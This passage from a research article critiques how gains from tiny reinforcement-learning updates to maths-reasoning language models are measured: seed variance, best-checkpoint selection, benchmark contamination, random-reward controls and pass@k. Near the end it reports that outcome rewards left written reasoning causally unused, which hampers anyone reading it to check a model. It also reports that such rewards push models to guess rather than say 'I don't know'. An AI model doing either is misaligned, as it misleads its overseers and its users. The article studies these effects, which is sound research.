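where s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. These estimates imply an s of about 5 points. Many of the experiments on small updates used between one and three seeds, so they can detect a collapse but not a two-point advantage.

### Picking the best run

Lu and colleagues report each model's best score across its saved checkpoints. On GSM8K they tested every 25 steps of a 348-step run, which gives about 14 scores to choose from. If 14 models were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be on average 1.7 standard deviations above their true score. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller than that. But the untrained model is scored only once, so the procedure favours every trained model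 over it. Choosing the best of several learning rates by test score has the same effect.

Lu and colleagues also published results for their other settings, which allow a fairer comparison. On Llama 3 8B, the 12 deletion settings they tried average 82.9%, and the four full fine-tuning settings average 82.7%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the averages are 51.6% and 51.3%. The claim that deletion matches full fine-tuning at this size holds up well because it doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but the averages are too close to support a claim that deletion is better.

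### Testing published models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested public models that other groups had trained for mathematics, using the same software and hardware for every model. The table gives some of the average scores, in percent. Each AIME score is the mean of ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
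| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from the small DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models produced real gains on MATH-500, but the scores mostly stayed below those from Alibaba's own instruction training.

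The results in the two AIME columns are the most worrying. LIMR, trained on a small selected set of problems, gained 10 points on the 2024 test but lost about one on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, since models trained to imitate long worked solutions kept their gains on both tests. Another possible reason is that the 2024 problems were already public when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, while the 2025 problems did not yet exist. These models date from early 2025 and have at most seven billion weights, so the results apply to those recipes and not to reinforcement learning in general.

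### Memorised test problems

One way to look for memorised problems is to cut off the end of each question and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with the Qwen2.5 models. These are the scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Whole problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
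| MATH-500 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The model still answered nearly one in five MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text, and the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 20.7%. A model that reasons from the question alone should usually fail when much of the question is missing, though some answers can be guessed from the opening. On LiveMathBench, the model kept about half of its small score at 60%, a larger share than on MATH-500. The truncation test therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of memorised problems.

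Alibaba filtered its training data by removing any text that shared an ordered sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test problem, if that sequence covered at least 60% of the shorter of the two. For a 40-token problem inside a longer text, the threshold is 24 tokens. A reworded copy of the problem could share fewer tokens than that and stay in the data.

Contamination matters especially for very small updates, because making memorised answers easier to retrieve may take few parameters.

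Splitting a benchmark into training and test problems does not solve this, because the pretraining data may include both sets, and the two sets may be too similar. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on the test problems scored hardly better than models trained on the official training set. They conclude that such benchmarks can no longer distinguish better methods from worse ones. Problems written after the model's release, or newly generated ones, are a better test.

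### Rewards with no information

A random reward is a useful control, because it can't teach the model which answers are right. In 2025 the paper *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several faulty rewards. Chandak and colleagues quote its gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 26.5 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 |
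| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 16.4 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced about three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, so only about 7 of the 29 points on this model depended on the reward being right. The faulty rewards often brought no gain on Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which come from other developers.

It is odd that a random reward does anything. If the advantage A is independent of the answer y and averages zero, the expected update is zero as well. Even if A had a nonzero average, the update would cancel, because

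Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a simple case, a choice between two equally good options. REINFORCE behaved as this formula predicts. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting model already preferred.

Clipping can cause such a drift. With a limit of 20%, a rare answer whose probability has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12 no longer benefits from rewards that happen to be high, but low ones still push it down. For an answer that starts at 0.90, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. Random rewards would then reinforce the model's habits. If those habits are good but the model follows them inconsistently, its score rises.

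This would also explain why the effect depends on the model family. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicting results about single training examples and inaccurate rewards to how well the model already fits the task. *Spurious Rewards* also reports a low starting score for its model, about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Better formatting could therefore account for a large part of every gain in the table.

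### New skill or easier access to an old one?

A model may fail a problem because it can't solve it, or because it solves it only occasionally. Researchers usually distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or 92%. On such problems, training that raises the 2% to 90% increases pass@1 by 88 percentage points but pass@128 by only about 8.

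Researchers usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two correct answers in 128 give a pass@8 of 12%.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions, and often overtake them, when given many attempts at each problem (large k). They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find a consistent fall in pass@k, but in their results DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 also narrowed, from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.6 at five and 0.2 at ten. The lead of a model trained to imitate reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

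Other results point towards new abilities. Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-weight Mistral model whose lead on AIME and AMC stayed between 13 and 30 percentage points for every k up to 128. Lu and colleagues tested Deletion Tuning in the same way, with 128 samples per problem.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained (GSM8K) | 53.2 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
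| Llama 3 8B, deletions | 81.8 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained (six tests) | 27.4 | 56.2 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, deletions | 49.4 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

On GSM8K, the untrained Llama failed about 62 problems in all 128 attempts, while the trained model failed about five. The trained model therefore solved at least 57 problems that the original model had failed every time. Lu and colleagues describe this as acquiring new capabilities.

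The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 128 failed attempts do not show that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 128 times in 28% of cases. The answers were also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which works poorly for the untrained models. Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.4% this way and 40.2% when it always chose its most probable token. The Llama lead loses 24 of its 29 points by k = 128. The simplest interpretation is that training mainly made the models produce good solutions more reliably, and also made some very unlikely solutions likely enough to find. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 90% is valuable to users whether it is called greater reliability or a new ability.

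### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Zhu and colleagues derived accuracy guarantees for TinyLoRA updates that give a stronger answer to the worry that a gain is an accident of the training problems. The guarantees limit, with 95% confidence, how far accuracy on new problems can fall below accuracy on the training problems. They are useful only because the updates are tiny. The limit for the TinyLoRA students was 7 to 8 percentage points in most of the fields. For a rank-1 LoRA update with three million parameters, stored at 2.3 bits each, it would be about 230 points even with 456,000 training problems, which guarantees nothing because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points.

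For problems from a different source, which these guarantees do not cover, Zhu and colleagues show that a set of labelled problems from that source is enough, and that the size of the update then no longer matters. With m′ fresh problems and one recorded result for each, the standard allowance is about

√(ln 20 / 2m′).

The bound is 3.9 points for 1,000 problems and 22 points for 30. A test set of 1,000 new problems therefore gives a tighter guarantee than the size of the update does, as long as nobody used those problems to choose the model.

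Neither guarantee shows why the score rose. Zhu and colleagues required the model to put its answer between particular tags in their database task and in a box in their general-knowledge task. Some of the guaranteed improvement over the untrained model may come from following these formatting rules better.

### Right answers and unused reasoning

A checked answer also reveals little about the reasoning before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured whether its answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and calculated

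importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, p_T is that probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Suppose p_T is 0.9. If the answer has a probability of 0.1 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.9 afterwards, the importance is about 0.28 nats. If it has a probability of 0.88 from the start, the importance is about 0.0005 nats, because the reasoning barely changes the probability.

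Training with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy, but the importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also asked another model to infer the answer from the reasoning alone, and this became harder after training on 17 tasks. In a matrix puzzle, for example, the trained model's accuracy rose while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant and uninformative, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

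Unused reasoning is a problem for anyone who reads it to check what a model is doing, but it isn't always a fault, since an easy question may not need any reasoning. Adding a reward for important and sufficient reasoning avoided the damage, improving both measures while keeping the accuracy. A little supervised training on good examples beforehand did the same.

A right-or-wrong reward can also teach a model to guess instead of saying "I don't know". Both "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. If it learns to guess on those 20 and gets four right, its accuracy rises by four points, but its wrong answers rise from 20 to 36. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this effect among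 the reasons to doubt reported gains, along with contamination and unequal computing budgets for the trained and untrained models.

### A minimum report

A claim that a small update has aligned a model needs more than two benchmark scores. A reader could judge it from the following:

1. The untrained model's score in the same software, with a suitable prompt, enough room to finish its answers and a few solved examples. A run with a random or format-only reward shows how much of the gain depends on the real one.
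2. Scores for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA, each with its own learning rate and the same number of sampled answers. The researchers should choose settings and checkpoints on problems that they don't use for the final test.
3. Results from at least two model families, and for Qwen models in particular, a test written after the model's release.
4. The spread across several training seeds, plus at least ten test runs on any benchmark with only 30 or 40 problems.
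5. Tests of abilities the training was not meant to change, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.
6. The KL divergence from the starting model, on the new task and on unrelated prompts, with its direction and units.
7. A measure of success that the reward did not use. After training on a preference model, this could be fresh human judgements. After safety training, it could be kinds of attack that the training data left out. For checked answers, it could be the number of confident mistakes.

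Lu and colleagues' study of Deletion Tuning covers much of this list. It includes a tuned full fine-tuning baseline, two model families, six tests of old abilities and a KL measurement. But it reports results from the best checkpoint and gives no spread across training seeds. It runs the tests of old abilities only on the Llama models trained on school mathematics, and none of the tests measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.
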